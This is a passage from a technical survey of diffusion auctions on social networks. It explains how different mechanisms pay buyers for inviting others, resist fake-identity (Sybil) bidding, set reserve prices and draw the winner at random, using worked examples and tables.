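Returning revenue makes sense for an organiser not seeking a profit, such as a government selling property confiscated from criminals, but it is hard to do without changing how people behave. Gu and colleagues show that the usual method, which divides the money by the number of participants, discourages invitations. In their example of a second-price auction with three buyers, who have values of 2, 3 and 4, the winner gets 2/3 back. If she invites someone who doesn't affect the price, she gets only 1/2.

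Their own framework works with any incentive compatible diffusion auction. For each first-level branch, the organiser calculates what the auction would have earned without that branch, multiplies this by the branch's share of all buyers, and returns the resulting amount to the branch. Nobody in the branch can influence the revenue figure, and inviting more people increases the branch's share.

With IDM on the example network, the organiser can return nothing. There are only two first-level branches, and the revenue without either of them is zero. Suppose the seller also knows f, who values the item at 25. IDM still earns 30, and the organiser can now return most of it:

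| Branch | Share of buyers | Revenue without the branch | Amount returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 3/5 | 25 | 15 |
| d | 1/5 | 25 | 5 |
| f | 1/5 | 30 | 6 |

The seller returns 26 and keeps 4. A parameter α between 0 and 1 determines how a's branch divides its 15. If a had invited nobody, she would have been one of three buyers and received a third of 25, or 8.33. Her invitations increase the branch's total by 6.67. She receives the 8.33 plus a fraction α of the increase, and b and c share the rest. With α at one-half, a receives 11.67, and b and c receive 1.67 each. IDM already pays a 20, and the 11.67 is added to that.

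The new auction is individually rational if the original one is individually rational and non-deficit. It is non-deficit if the original auction never earns less when more people take part. IDM meets this condition, because extra buyers and invitations can only raise a branch's best bid or create new branches.

As the network grows, the amount the seller keeps approaches zero if each branch's share of the buyers also approaches zero. If the seller has a fixed number of equally large branches, she may keep more. With 20 such branches, the limit is a tenth of the highest possible value.

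### Efficient auctions that allow overbidding

An organiser who wants to sell the item to the highest bidder without risking a deficit has to weaken incentive compatibility. Jeong and Lee's *groupwise-pivotal referral mechanism*, which Lee first proposed as the multilevel mechanism, does this by keeping IDM's payment rule but always selling to the highest bidder.

With honest bids on the example network, c pays 50, a receives 20 and the seller keeps 30, the same as under IDM. But a can gain by bidding 80. Since c still wins, c's price rises to 80 and a receives 50. Under IDM, a would win with the same bid and pay 30 for an item worth 20 to her.

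Guo and Hao explain that a buyer still never loses by inviting more people if everyone else's reports stay the same. But she can gain by bidding above her true value, so honest bidding is not a dominant strategy. The auction is efficient according to the bids, but the highest bidder may not be the person who values the item most.

They also describe what Jeong calls the *referrer's dilemma*. Even if no buyer loses by sending her own invitations, buyers can be worse off when everyone sends them. Suppose the seller knows two buyers with values of 10 and 6, and each of them knows someone with a value of 9. Without invitations, the buyer with a value of 10 wins, pays 6 and gains 4. If both buyers invite the people they know, she still wins, but she pays 9 and gains only 1. No other buyer gains anything, and the seller earns 3 more.

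In Xiao and colleagues' participation VCG mechanism, a bidder can also gain by overbidding but not by underbidding or withholding invitations. They call this guarantee *weak incentive compatibility* and prove that the mechanism raises the most revenue of any auction that is efficient, individually rational and weakly incentive compatible.

Their *interruption VCG mechanism* is fully incentive compatible but not efficient. An "interruption" buyer is one who would become the sole highest bidder if she invited nobody. In the example, only c is one. If a's value were 40, a would be one too, because she would outbid d if she invited nobody. Xiao and colleagues report that this mechanism's revenue is never below that of the best-known earlier mechanisms. A variant called δ-IVCG is also incentive compatible and never runs a deficit, but it lacks the original's protection against fake names.

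All the mechanisms in the following table are individually rational:

| Mechanism | Efficient | Non-deficit | Incentive guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | yes | no | incentive compatible |
| IDM | no | yes | incentive compatible |
| Other critical diffusion mechanisms | no | yes | incentive compatible, with smaller rewards for inviting |
| Fair diffusion mechanism | no | yes | incentive compatible |
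| Redistribution framework applied to IDM | no | yes | incentive compatible |
| Groupwise-pivotal referral mechanism | yes | yes | no loss from inviting more people, but overbidding can pay |
| Participation VCG | yes | yes | no gain from underbidding or withholding invitations, but overbidding can pay |
| Interruption VCG and δ-IVCG | no | yes | incentive compatible |

### Maximising revenue when values are roughly known

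None of these mechanisms uses information about what buyers are likely to be willing to pay. A seller who has such information can set a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which she will sell. Myerson showed in 1981 that if buyers' values come independently from the same well-behaved distribution and the seller knows all the buyers, her best choice is a second-price auction with a particular reserve price. When values are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, that reserve is half the maximum.

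Zhang, Zheng and Zhao (2023) prove in *Optimal Diffusion Auctions* that no incentive compatible and individually rational diffusion auction can have higher expected revenue than Myerson's auction would if the seller could contact all the same buyers directly. A seller can reach this limit if she knows exactly how many buyers there are. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the seller announces that she will run Myerson's auction if exactly four buyers take part and cancel the sale if there are fewer. On the example network, c wins and pays 50. Buyer a cannot gain by leaving anyone out, because that would cancel the sale.

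The seller must also discourage buyers from reducing a larger group to four. If more than four take part, the seller sells only to a buyer who could have reduced the number to four and won. That buyer pays the lowest price she could have obtained by doing so. If there is no such buyer, the seller keeps the item.

A wrong guess can be expensive. If the seller had planned for three buyers in the example, she would sell nothing. Buyer a could reduce the number to three by inviting only one of b and c, but that buyer would still outbid her. Zhang and colleagues prove that no diffusion auction is optimal on every network. Such an auction would have to run Myerson's auction among all participants, whatever their number, and buyers would then withhold invitations.

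Zhang and colleagues look for an auction that guarantees a fixed share of the optimal revenue on any network. IDM and the other critical diffusion mechanisms guarantee no such share, since they raise no revenue when the network is a line. Their alternative, the *Closest Winner of Myerson's*, sells to the first buyer in the critical sequence who would have won Myerson's auction if she had invited nobody. She pays what she would have paid in that case, and nobody receives a reward. Without the reserve price, it is the same as the critical diffusion mechanism that cancels all of a buyer's invitations.

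If all buyers' values follow the same distribution, this mechanism's share of the optimal revenue is at least the reserve price divided by the highest possible value. For evenly spread values, that guarantee is one-half. The worst case is a long line, where the seller in effect asks each buyer in turn whether she will pay the reserve price. Someone almost certainly says yes, so if values are spread evenly up to 100, revenue is close to 50, while an auction with everyone present would earn close to 100. The guarantee can be much lower for a distribution with few high values, and is about 24% in one of the paper's examples.

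Selling to the first suitable buyer can prevent the seller from reaching better ones. Suppose she has two contacts, one of whom is the only link to a large group. The mechanism earns about 83% of the highest possible value, but the seller could earn nearly all of it by ignoring both contacts' bids. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the reserve price for buyers close to the seller.

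They simulated four mechanisms, including IDM, on random networks of 50 to 300 buyers, with values evenly spread between 0 and 1. The best one added 0.2 to the reserve price for direct contacts and 0.1 for buyers one step further away. But in every version with reserve prices, losing buyers receive nothing for their invitations, so the results depend on people inviting others when they have nothing to gain.

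### Adding a reserve price to IDM

The seller can also combine a reserve price with IDM's rewards. *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each h<sub>i</sub> in the payment formulas with the reserve price r whenever r is higher, and allows only buyers who bid at least r to win. If there is a sale, revenue is h<sub>1</sub> or r, whichever is higher. With a reserve of 40 on the example network, c pays 50, a receives 10 and the seller keeps 40. With a reserve of 50, a receives nothing and the seller keeps 50.

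The reserve can also improve efficiency. On the line with values of 0 and 1, a reserve of 0.5 stops the first buyer from winning, so the second buyer gets the item and pays 0.5, all of which goes to the seller. As with any reserve price, the item may go unsold because nobody bids enough.

The best reserve depends on the sizes of the first-level branches. The more buyers a branch contains, the higher its best bid is likely to be, so the seller can set a higher reserve. But buyers can change the sizes by withholding invitations. In an example from Huang and colleagues, values lie between 0 and 1 and there are three branches of two buyers each, so the best reserve is about 0.577. If the winner doesn't invite the other buyer in her branch, the best reserve falls to 0.566 and she pays less. An auction that calculates the best reserve from the invitations it receives is therefore not incentive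 compatible.

Setting a separate reserve for each branch has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier mechanism, maxViVa, because it sets a higher reserve for a contact with more people behind her, which discourages her from inviting them.

Their solution is to fix one reserve in advance. If values are spread evenly up to a maximum of v̄, and the seller expects every first-level branch to contain at least k buyers, the reserve is

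$$\gamma=\frac{\bar v}{(k+1)^{1/k}}.$$

With k = 1, this is Myerson's reserve of half the maximum. It rises to about 58% of the maximum with k = 2 and 63% with k = 3. The seller can estimate k from past auctions, or use k = 1 if she does not know it. But if buyers expect to return, they may withhold invitations now to keep future reserves low.

Huang and colleagues compare their auction's expected revenue with what Myerson's auction would earn if the seller could reach everyone herself. If she has ρ contacts, their auction earns at least 1 − 1/ρ of that amount, whatever the rest of the network looks like. This lower bound is 50% with two contacts and 90% with ten. Their auction also earns more, on average, than Myerson's auction among her contacts alone, provided there is anyone else to invite.

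For a seller with one contact, the 1 − 1/ρ guarantee is zero, but with a reserve she can still expect to earn almost half the maximum value in a large network, compared with zero under ordinary IDM. Huang and colleagues prove the guarantee only for evenly spread values. They show how to calculate reserves for other distributions, but finding a single good reserve in advance can be harder.

No one has yet found the best auction for a seller who has only a rough idea of the network. *Optimal Diffusion Auctions* leaves this problem for future work, and Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on drawing the winner at random still describes the revenue-maximising diffusion auction as unknown.

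## Choosing a single-item auction that fake identities cannot exploit

IDM protects the seller from a deficit but does not protect buyers from one another's fake identities. On the example network, c pays b's bid of 50, and a receives the difference between that price and d's bid of 30. Chen and colleagues point out that a can raise the price by opening a second account, a<sub>1</sub>, inviting it along with b and c, and bidding 89 under its name. Buyer c then pays 89, and a's reward rises from 20 to 59.

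Participant a needs the second name because she would win the item herself if she bid 89 under her own. With two names, she uses the fake one to set the price and the real one to pass the item on.

To choose the best fake bid, a needs to know roughly what c will bid, but she loses little if she guesses wrong. Any fake bid between 50 and 90 increases her reward. If she bids more than 90, a<sub>1</sub> wins and pays 90, while a receives 60 under her own name. She then pays a net 30 for an item worth 20 to her, so she loses 10, and welfare falls from 90 to 20.

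Under IDM, a buyer can also use a fake bidder to earn a reward when they would otherwise earn nothing. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a fake bid of 0.9 raises the winner's price from 0.1 to 0.9, and the buyer who added it receives 0.8.

Unlike the attacks on VCG, this one doesn't directly reduce the seller's revenue, which stays at 30 because IDM's revenue depends only on bids from outside a's branch. Instead, buyer c's gain falls from 40 to 1. Buyer a gains nothing extra from a long chain of fake names, since IDM pays each name only for the increase in price at its own step.

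Auctions that return revenue to buyers have a different weakness. Chen and colleagues show that under the network-based redistribution mechanism, a losing buyer can raise her payout from 8.33 to 12.50 by inventing one contact, because payouts depend on the number of names. The redistribution framework of Gu and colleagues has the same problem. When the seller also knows f, it returns 5 to d, who is one of five buyers. If d invents a contact, her branch contains two of the six buyers and receives 8.33.

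### Which accounts the network can clear

An organiser can use the invitations to show that some accounts are genuine. Chen and colleagues build a list of them as follows:

1. Start with the seller, her contacts and any accounts that outside evidence shows to be genuine.
2. Add every account that the news can reach from two different accounts on the list, by routes that have no other account in common.
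3. Repeat the second step until there is nobody left to add.

The method works because every route to a fake account passes through its owner, so two such routes can never be separate.

Without outside evidence, the list contains exactly the buyers who head the first-level branches. In the example network, these are a and d.

The list is only as reliable as the seller's knowledge of her contacts. If participant *a* had two addresses among those contacts, she could invite a fake account from both, and the method would wrongly treat that account as genuine.

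### Why deleting the other accounts fails

Chen and colleagues show that deleting every account that is not on the list and running IDM on the rest isn't even incentive compatible. They call this the *overly sensitive mechanism*.

The counterexample has two contacts, who value the item at 12 and 7, and a third buyer, whom both contacts know and who values it at 9. If both contacts invite her, the organiser can rule out that she is fake, and the 12-buyer wins and pays 9. If the 12-buyer does not invite her, she can hear of the sale only through the other contact. The organiser then cannot rule out that she is fake and deletes her, so the 12-buyer pays only 7.

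A contact can also use this trick to win an item she would otherwise lose. Suppose d also knows c in the example network. If both a and d invite c, the organiser clears c, and c wins the item. If d doesn't invite c, the organiser deletes c, and d wins the item for 20 and gains 10.

Deletion lets buyers remove real rivals who would have heard of the sale anyway. A better rule would keep everyone's bids but stop suspicious bids from raising the reward of the person who might have made them.

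### The Sybil tax mechanism

Chen and colleagues' first solution, the *Sybil tax mechanism*, follows this principle. Like IDM, it treats the sale as a series of resales along the highest bidder's critical sequence, but each buyer in the sequence has separate buying and selling prices.

1. Find the highest bidder and list her critical sequence.
2. Set each buyer's buying price, h<sub>i</sub>, to the highest bid from outside her branch.
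3. Set the selling price, q<sub>i</sub>, of each buyer before the last to the highest bid that cannot be her own. This covers all bids from outside her branch. It also covers any cleared accounts that are inside her branch but outside the next buyer's, together with everyone in those accounts' branches.
4. Sell the item to the first buyer who bids at least her selling price. If there is no such buyer, the highest bidder wins.
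5. Charge the winner her buying price, and pay each buyer before her q<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>.

The next buyer's buying price, h<sub>i+1</sub>, is never below q<sub>i</sub>. The seller keeps the difference between them, which is the "tax" in the mechanism's name. If w is the winner's position in the sequence, revenue is

$$h_1+\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(h_{i+1}-q_i).$$

On the example network, a's buying price is d's 30. Her selling price is also 30, because b's bid could be her own. Her value of 20 is below that, so the item moves on to c, who pays 50. Buyer a earns nothing, and the seller gets all 50. If a adds the fake bid of 89, c's price rises, but the extra money goes to the seller:

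| | c pays | a receives | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, honest | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| IDM, fake bid of 89 | 89 | 59 | 30 |
| Tax mechanism, honest | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tax mechanism, fake bid of 89 | 89 | 0 | 89 |

A seller could therefore profit by planting such a bid herself. The definition of Sybil-proofness covers only fake identities that buyers create for their own benefit.

To prove that the mechanism is Sybil-proof, Chen and colleagues show that a buyer can always do at least as well with one name as with several. If several of her names appear in the critical sequence, they are next to one another. If one of them wins, she could have won by submitting the highest of her bids under her real name, and she would have paid no more. If none of them wins, her total reward is at most what she would have received under one name for bringing in the same cleared accounts. Under VCG,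 by contrast, she collects the full reward for each name.

Protecting against fake identities makes it easier for buyers early in the sequence to keep the item. If a's value were 40, she would win instead of c under the tax mechanism. IDM would offer her b's bid of 50 for passing the item on, but the tax mechanism cannot, because she might have invented b.

### When nobody is paid to invite

Without outside evidence, the tax mechanism never pays anyone. A buyer can earn a reward only by bringing in a cleared account that depends on her invitation, but the network alone cannot clear an account that can hear of the sale only through her. Chen and colleagues prove that every buyer except the winner therefore pays nothing and receives nothing.

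Every selling price then equals the buying price, so the item goes to the first buyer in the sequence who bids at least as much as everyone outside her branch. This rule is the same as the critical diffusion mechanism that cancels all of a buyer's invitations when calculating her reward. Apart from ties, it is also the same as the interruption VCG mechanism. An organiser with no outside evidence can therefore run the tax mechanism without working out which accounts are genuine.

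Buyers are therefore indifferent about inviting anyone. Such auctions need to assume that people pass on news of the auction even when they gain nothing from doing so, which Zhang and Tang (2023) call "kindness" in *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks*.

Zhang and Tang's own mechanism pays for invitations, but it isn't Sybil-proof in the sense used here. It always sells to the highest bidder, so on the example network a could bid 89 under her own name, lose to c and receive 59. Their definition of Sybil-proofness allows this because it requires only that fake identities earn a buyer no more than she could get under one name, including by overbidding. Similarly, a comparison table by Zhang and colleagues lists the groupwise-pivotal referral mechanism as Sybil-proof but not incentive compatible. Under the stricter definition, a Sybil-proof mechanism must also be incentive compatible.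 An organiser should therefore check which definition a paper uses.

### The Sybil cluster mechanism

Chen and colleagues' second solution, the *Sybil cluster mechanism*, restores some rewards by crediting each cleared account to one inviter, even if several people invited it.

1. Group the accounts into *clusters*. Each cluster consists of one cleared account, its head, and all the uncleared accounts that the news can reach from her without passing through another cleared account. Any of these could be the head's own fake identities.
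2. Measure how many steps each cluster is from the seller, counting a whole cluster as one step.
3. For each cluster, consider the clusters that invited its head and are one step closer to the seller. Choose one of them at random, with equal probabilities, and ignore invitations from all the others.
4. Run the tax mechanism on the remaining network, but keep the original list of cleared accounts.

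This changes nothing on the example network, where a still receives nothing because neither b nor c is cleared. But suppose d also knows b, and both a and d invite her. Buyer b is now cleared, and a coin toss decides whether a or d gets the credit. If a gets it, her buying price is 30 and her selling price is b's 50, so she receives 20 and the seller keeps 30. If d gets it, a receives nothing and the seller keeps 50. On average, a earns 10 if she invites both b and c, and nothing if she leaves either out. Buyer d earns nothing in either case, because she is not critical to c.

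Chen and colleagues' own example has 13 buyers in four clusters:

| Head | Values in the cluster | Who invites the head |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 12, 19 | the seller |
| B | 5, 13, 17, 29, 31 | the seller |
| I | 15, 21 | members of A's and B's clusters |
| K | 11, 23, 26 | members of I's and B's clusters |

The highest bidder, with a value of 31, is in B's cluster. Her critical sequence is B, then the buyers with values of 13 and 17, and then herself. The 13-buyer invites I, and K can hear of the sale through the 17-buyer. B's cluster always gets the credit for K because it is closer to the seller than I's cluster. Either A's or B's cluster gets the credit for I.

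Suppose B's cluster gets the credit for I. The highest bid outside B's branch is then 19. The 13-buyer brings in I's cluster, which raises the highest bid to 21, and receives 2. The 17-buyer brings in K's cluster, which raises it to 26, and receives 5. The winner pays 29, so the seller keeps 22. If A's cluster gets the credit for I instead, the 13-buyer receives nothing and the seller keeps 24.

With honest bids, the other mechanisms would give the following results on the same network:

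| Mechanism | Winner's value | Total rewards | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price, contacts only | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| VCG | 31 | 15 | 14 |
| IDM | 31 | 3 | 26 |
| Tax mechanism | 31 | 0 | 29 |
| Cluster mechanism | 31 | 5 or 7 | 24 or 22 |

Fake identities do not help a buyer get more credit, because they all fall into her own cluster and the random choice is between clusters. They do not improve her chances or bring her closer to the seller. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is best for every possible outcome of the random choice, not only on average.

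The disadvantage is that the seller may pay for invitations she didn't need. In another of their examples, she has two contacts who each value the item at 5, and both invite the same two buyers, with values of 10 and 15. Under IDM, nobody is critical to the winner, so the seller keeps the full price of 10. Under the cluster mechanism, the same contact gets credit for both newcomers half the time. That contact then receives 5, and the seller keeps 5.

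The rewards also let participants profit from fake accounts with the help of an accomplice. Suppose that, in the original example, d invites a's fake account, a<sub>1</sub>, either as a favour or because she believes it belongs to a real person. The news can now reach a<sub>1</sub> by two separate routes, so the organiser clears the account. If a<sub>1</sub> bids 89, c pays 89, and half the time a gets the credit and receives 59. Under the tax mechanism, a would still receive nothing.

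Zhang and colleagues list both mechanisms as vulnerable to collusion, which neither is designed to withstand. Under the tax mechanism, for example, a would win the item for free if d agreed to stay away.

### What Sybil-proof auctions cannot guarantee

Both mechanisms always give at least as much welfare and revenue as a second-price auction among the seller's contacts if everyone bids honestly and sends their invitations. Chen and colleagues also prove that, without outside evidence, the tax mechanism never earns less than IDM, which in turn never earns less than VCG. VCG does best on welfare, followed by IDM, the tax mechanism and the cluster mechanism. The cluster mechanism earns more than IDM on the original example network (50 versus 30) but less on the 13-buyer network.

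Chen and colleagues prove that no diffusion auction that is Sybil-proof, individually rational and non-deficit can guarantee any positive fraction of the maximum welfare. On a line where the first buyer values the item at 0 and the second at 1, both of their mechanisms give it to the first buyer, as IDM does.

Their proof uses a fake identity, but incentive compatibility alone causes the problem. The argument is much like the two-buyer one that rules out an efficient auction without a deficit. Suppose an auction guaranteed 10% of the maximum, the seller knows only a, and a knows only b, who values the item at 100. Buyer b must win whenever a bids less than 10. To get a to invite b when a's value is just under 10, the auction must pay a almost 10 for losing, and it must pay her the same if she bids 0. But when a bids 0, b would win with any positive bid, so b pays nothing and the seller runs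 a deficit.

The same argument rules out any other fixed share, so an organiser cannot avoid the zero ratio by accepting fake identities and using IDM. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a limit on auctions without randomness, and they design auctions that draw the winner at random to get better results.

Chen and colleagues' second impossibility result is that no mechanism is best among those that are Sybil-proof, individually rational and non-deficit. For any such mechanism, another achieves higher welfare and revenue on some network, both by an arbitrarily large factor. To prove this, they add a reserve price to the tax mechanism by including an imaginary contact who bids that amount. If the reserve is just below the highest value, the buyer with that value gets the item and pays nearly that much. On other networks, the same reserve may be too high for anyone to buy.

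A moderate reserve can still be useful. If a's value were 40, a reserve of 45 would stop her from winning, and c would get the item for 50. When all buyers' values come from the same well-behaved distribution, the tax mechanism with Myerson's reserve is the same as the Closest Winner of Myerson's, so it earns at least half the optimal expected revenue on any network if values are uniformly distributed. This guarantee is consistent with the zero ratio because it applies to average revenue, not to the worst possible set of values.

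### Performance on simulated networks

Chen and colleagues simulated five mechanisms on networks of 100 buyers: the contacts-only auction, the tax and cluster mechanisms, IDM and VCG. They drew the buyers' values uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated the networks with Price's model, which produces a few very well-connected members. They ran 1,000 simulations for each density of links.

Both Sybil-proof mechanisms had much higher welfare and revenue than the contacts-only auction. Their welfare was close to the maximum, especially on denser networks, where fewer buyers are critical to others. The tax mechanism raised the most revenue. The cluster mechanism raised slightly less than IDM but more than VCG.

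The choice of values makes high welfare likely. A buyer who stops the item from reaching the highest bidder must have outbid everyone outside her branch. If her branch contains 10 of the 100 buyers, the highest of the other 90 values averages about 0.99, so hardly any welfare is lost when she wins. The loss could be much greater if one buyer valued the item far more than the rest, or if the network were closer to a line.

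The simulations also assume that everyone is honest, even under VCG and IDM, so they show the loss from protection when nobody cheats but not the harm it prevents. Under the tax mechanism, honesty includes inviting others for no reward. If nobody did so on the example network, d would win and the seller would earn 20 instead of 50.

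## Drawing the winner at random to recover efficiency

The zero welfare guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved for Sybil-proof auctions applies only when the same reports always produce the same winner. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues drop that restriction with their *probabilistic diffusion mechanism* (PDM), which draws the winner at random with probabilities that depend on the bids.

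### A lottery on a line

PDM needs a highest permitted bid, which counts as 1. Suppose the seller knows only buyer 1, who knows only buyer 2, and so on. Write m<sub>i</sub> for the highest bid ahead of buyer i and v* for the highest bid overall. The chances of winning are

$$\pi_i=\max(0,\;v_i-m_i)\ \text{ for } i>1,\qquad \pi_1=1-v^*+v_1.$$

Each later buyer i whose bid v<sub>i</sub> exceeds the highest bid ahead of her, m<sub>i</sub>, wins with probability v<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>. Buyer 1 wins with the remaining probability. If a later buyer wins, she pays buyer 1 (m<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>)/2. If buyer 1 wins, nobody pays.

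Zhang and colleagues give an example with four buyers:

| Position | Value | Chance of winning | Payment if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Expected welfare is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.72. IDM would give the item to the first buyer, for a welfare of 0.2.

The lottery is easier to understand as a sale at a random price. The organiser treats buyer 1 as the item's owner and draws a price t uniformly between 0 and 1. Buyer 1 keeps the item if she bids at least t or if nobody does. Otherwise, the next buyer in line who bids at least t buys it from her for t. A later buyer i wins exactly when t falls between m<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub>, so the average price they pay when they win is the midpoint of that range.

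Nobody's bid affects the price t, so each buyer does best by bidding her true value. A later buyer wants to buy whenever t is below her value, and buyer 1 wants to sell whenever t is above her own value.

The midpoint also follows from a general formula for random auctions, which appears in work by Goldberg and Hartline (2004), *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*. If a bid of b wins with probability x(b), honest bidding maximises a bidder's expected gain only if x never falls as b rises and her expected payment is

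$$b\,x(b)-\int_0^b x(z)\,dz.$$

Here a bid b above m wins with probability x(b) = b − m, so the expected payment is (b² − m²)/2. Dividing by that probability gives an expected payment of (b + m)/2 when the bidder wins.

A price that ignores the bids is hard to avoid when one person has an item and another might want it. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) cites a proof by Hagerty and Rogerson that a mechanism must essentially use a fixed price if honesty is a dominant strategy for both traders and the seller receives everything the buyer pays. Any single price prevents some worthwhile trades. At a price of 0.5, for example, someone who values the item at 0 cannot sell it to someone who values it at 0.4. Drawing the price at random gives every such pair some chance of trading.

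### Why extra names do not pay

Suppose buyer 1 enters under several names, and s is the highest bid among them. If one of her names buys from another, the money stays with her, so only s matters. When the highest bid from anyone else is v* and s is no higher, her expected gain is

$$(1-v^*+s)\,v_1+\frac{v^{*2}-s^2}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to s is v<sub>1</sub> − s, so the gain is largest when s equals her true value, which she can achieve with one name.

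For example, a first buyer with a value of 0.2 who faces a bid of 0.9 expects to gain 0.445 if she is honest. If she adds a fake bid of 0.5, her expected gain falls to 0.40, because whenever t is between 0.2 and 0.5 she keeps an item she could have sold for more than it is worth to her. Under IDM, a fake bid raises the price the next buyer pays, but here it only makes a sale less likely.

A later buyer who uses several names expects to gain (s − m)v<sub>i</sub> − (s² − m²)/2, which is again largest when s equals her value v<sub>i</sub>.

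These proofs keep the usual limits on whom fake names can invite and who can invite them. The item is worth the same to the owner of the names whichever name wins it. The organiser must also reject bids above 1, because each chance of winning is a difference between bids, and the chances would otherwise add up to more than 1.

### Extending the lottery to a network

Zhang and colleagues extend PDM to other networks by first putting the buyers in line. The resulting mechanism, *f*-PDM, has three steps:

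1. Draw a random order of the buyers, using the invitations but not the bids. Anyone who is critical to another buyer must come before her.
2. Run PDM on that order.
3. Charge the first buyer in the order an extra ½x², where x is the highest bid from outside her branch.

Without the third step, the seller would earn nothing, because the first buyer receives everything the winner pays. The extra charge equals what a first buyer with a value of 0 could expect to earn by reselling the item to people outside her branch. Those people would have heard of the sale without her, so she cannot change x, and she keeps whatever her own invitations add.

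The charge never makes the first buyer's expected gain negative. Her expected gain before the charge is v<sub>1</sub> + ½(v* − v<sub>1</sub>)². Since x is at most v*, her expected gain after the charge is at least v<sub>1</sub>(1 − v*) + ½v<sub>1</sub>².

The order of buyers determines whether they invite others and whether fake names help them. Zhang and colleagues require an order that gives a buyer the best possible distribution of people ahead of her when she invites everyone. A *breadth-first* order meets this requirement by placing the seller's contacts first, in random order, then the buyers two steps away, and so on. A buyer's invitations and fake names can only add names further from the seller than she is, so they cannot affect who comes before her.

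Breadth-first orders are therefore Sybil-proof. A later buyer's gain depends only on her bids and the highest bid ahead of her. If a buyer comes first, her fake identities are all in her own branch, so they do not change the extra charge either.

A second Sybil-proof way to order buyers is to draw each one at random from those invited by the seller or by a buyer already in line. Zhang and colleagues note that the organiser could favour buyers with more contacts, which would encourage invitations but also reward fake contacts.

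Neither order protects a seller whose contact list includes the same person under two addresses, because that person is more likely to come first.

### The example network

With 100 as the highest permitted bid, the values in the example network become 0.2 for a, 0.3 for d, 0.5 for b and 0.9 for c. A breadth-first order starts with a and d, then places b and c. The four possible orders are equally likely:

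| Order | a wins | d wins | b wins | c wins | Expected welfare | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| a, d, c, b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.045 |
| d, a, b, c | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.405 |
| d, a, c, b | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.405 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.225 |

When a comes first, the highest bid outside her branch is d's 0.3, so she pays ½ × 0.09 = 0.045. When d comes first, the highest bid outside her branch is c's 0.9, so she pays ½ × 0.81 = 0.405.

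In the original units, the lottery's welfare averages 60.5 and its revenue 22.5. IDM achieves 90 and 30, and the tax mechanism achieves 90 and 50. The lottery produces less welfare than the other mechanisms on networks where they already find the best buyer. Even if a's value were 60, so that IDM stopped early and sold to a, the lottery's average welfare would be only 63, compared with 60 under IDM.

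The lottery can also do worse than a second-price auction among the seller's contacts. If a and d were the only buyers, the lottery would average 25.5 in welfare and 3.25 in revenue, while the second-price auction would yield 30 and 20. IDM and the tax mechanism never do worse than that auction when everyone is honest.

Under the lottery, unlike the tax mechanism, buyer a has a reason to invite c. Her expected gain is 20 if she does and 8 if she invites nobody. But only the first buyer in line receives any money from sales, and in a breadth-first order that buyer is always one of the seller's contacts, so everyone further out is still indifferent about passing on the news.

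### How much welfare the lottery guarantees

Buyers who don't outbid everyone ahead of them never win unless they come first, so the proof can ignore them and number the rest in order of increasing bids. Each later winner's value is at least the midpoint between her bid and the previous one. Expected welfare is therefore at least

$$v_1^2+\sum_{i>1}\frac{(v_i+v_{i-1})(v_i-v_{i-1})}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{v^{*2}}{2}.$$

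Zhang and colleagues express this as an approximation with two parameters. For any δ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{1}{2\delta}\,E[\text{welfare}]+\delta\;\ge\;v^*.$$

They describe this as a constant-factor guarantee, but the constant holds only after an allowance of δ. The guaranteed fraction of maximum welfare is v*/2, which is one-half when the best buyer's value equals the highest permitted bid and approaches zero as her value does. On a line with values of 0 and 0.01, the second buyer wins only 1% of the time, so expected welfare is 1% of the maximum.

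The organiser therefore needs a good estimate of the highest value. If the highest permitted bid is V in money, the guarantee is v*²/(2V). On the example network, raising V from 100 to 200 while everyone's values stay the same would reduce average welfare from 60.5 to 42.75 and halve revenue to 11.25.

No other distribution of prices would guarantee a fixed share of the maximum for all values. Suppose the first buyer in a line of two values the item at a thousandth of what the second does. The mechanism can achieve a substantial share of the maximum only if the random price often falls between their two values. The ranges from 0.001 to 1, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and so on don't overlap, and there are infinitely many of them, so the price cannot have the same positive minimum chance of falling in each. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether another kind of mechanism could guarantee a fixed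 share.

When many buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest value is almost certainly close to 1. With 50 buyers, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one value exceeds 0.9, in which case the guarantee is at least 45% of the maximum. Welfare averages about 0.75, because the winner is usually the first buyer whose value exceeds t, and her value is on average halfway between t and 1. The tax mechanism came close to the maximum in Chen and colleagues' simulations with evenly spread values, so an organiser who expects such values gives up about a quarter of the welfare to protect against a network like the line.

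The lottery's guarantee does not depend on how far the best buyer is from the seller. An earlier lottery lacks this advantage. *Incentivising Diffusion while Preserving Differential Privacy* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) randomises the winner to stop outsiders from inferring bids from the result. Its *layered* mechanism fixes the total chance of winning for buyers at each distance from the seller, such as one-half for her contacts, a quarter for the next group and an eighth for the next. In the example network, c would then win at most a quarter of the time, whatever her value, and the item would go unsold a quarter of the time.

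Jia and colleagues also designed a *recursive* mechanism that gives buyers a better chance of winning when they invite more people. In simulations on three real social networks, its welfare was at most 2.62% below that of a similar private auction in which everyone took part from the start. They did not prove a lower limit on its welfare.

### What the seller can expect to earn

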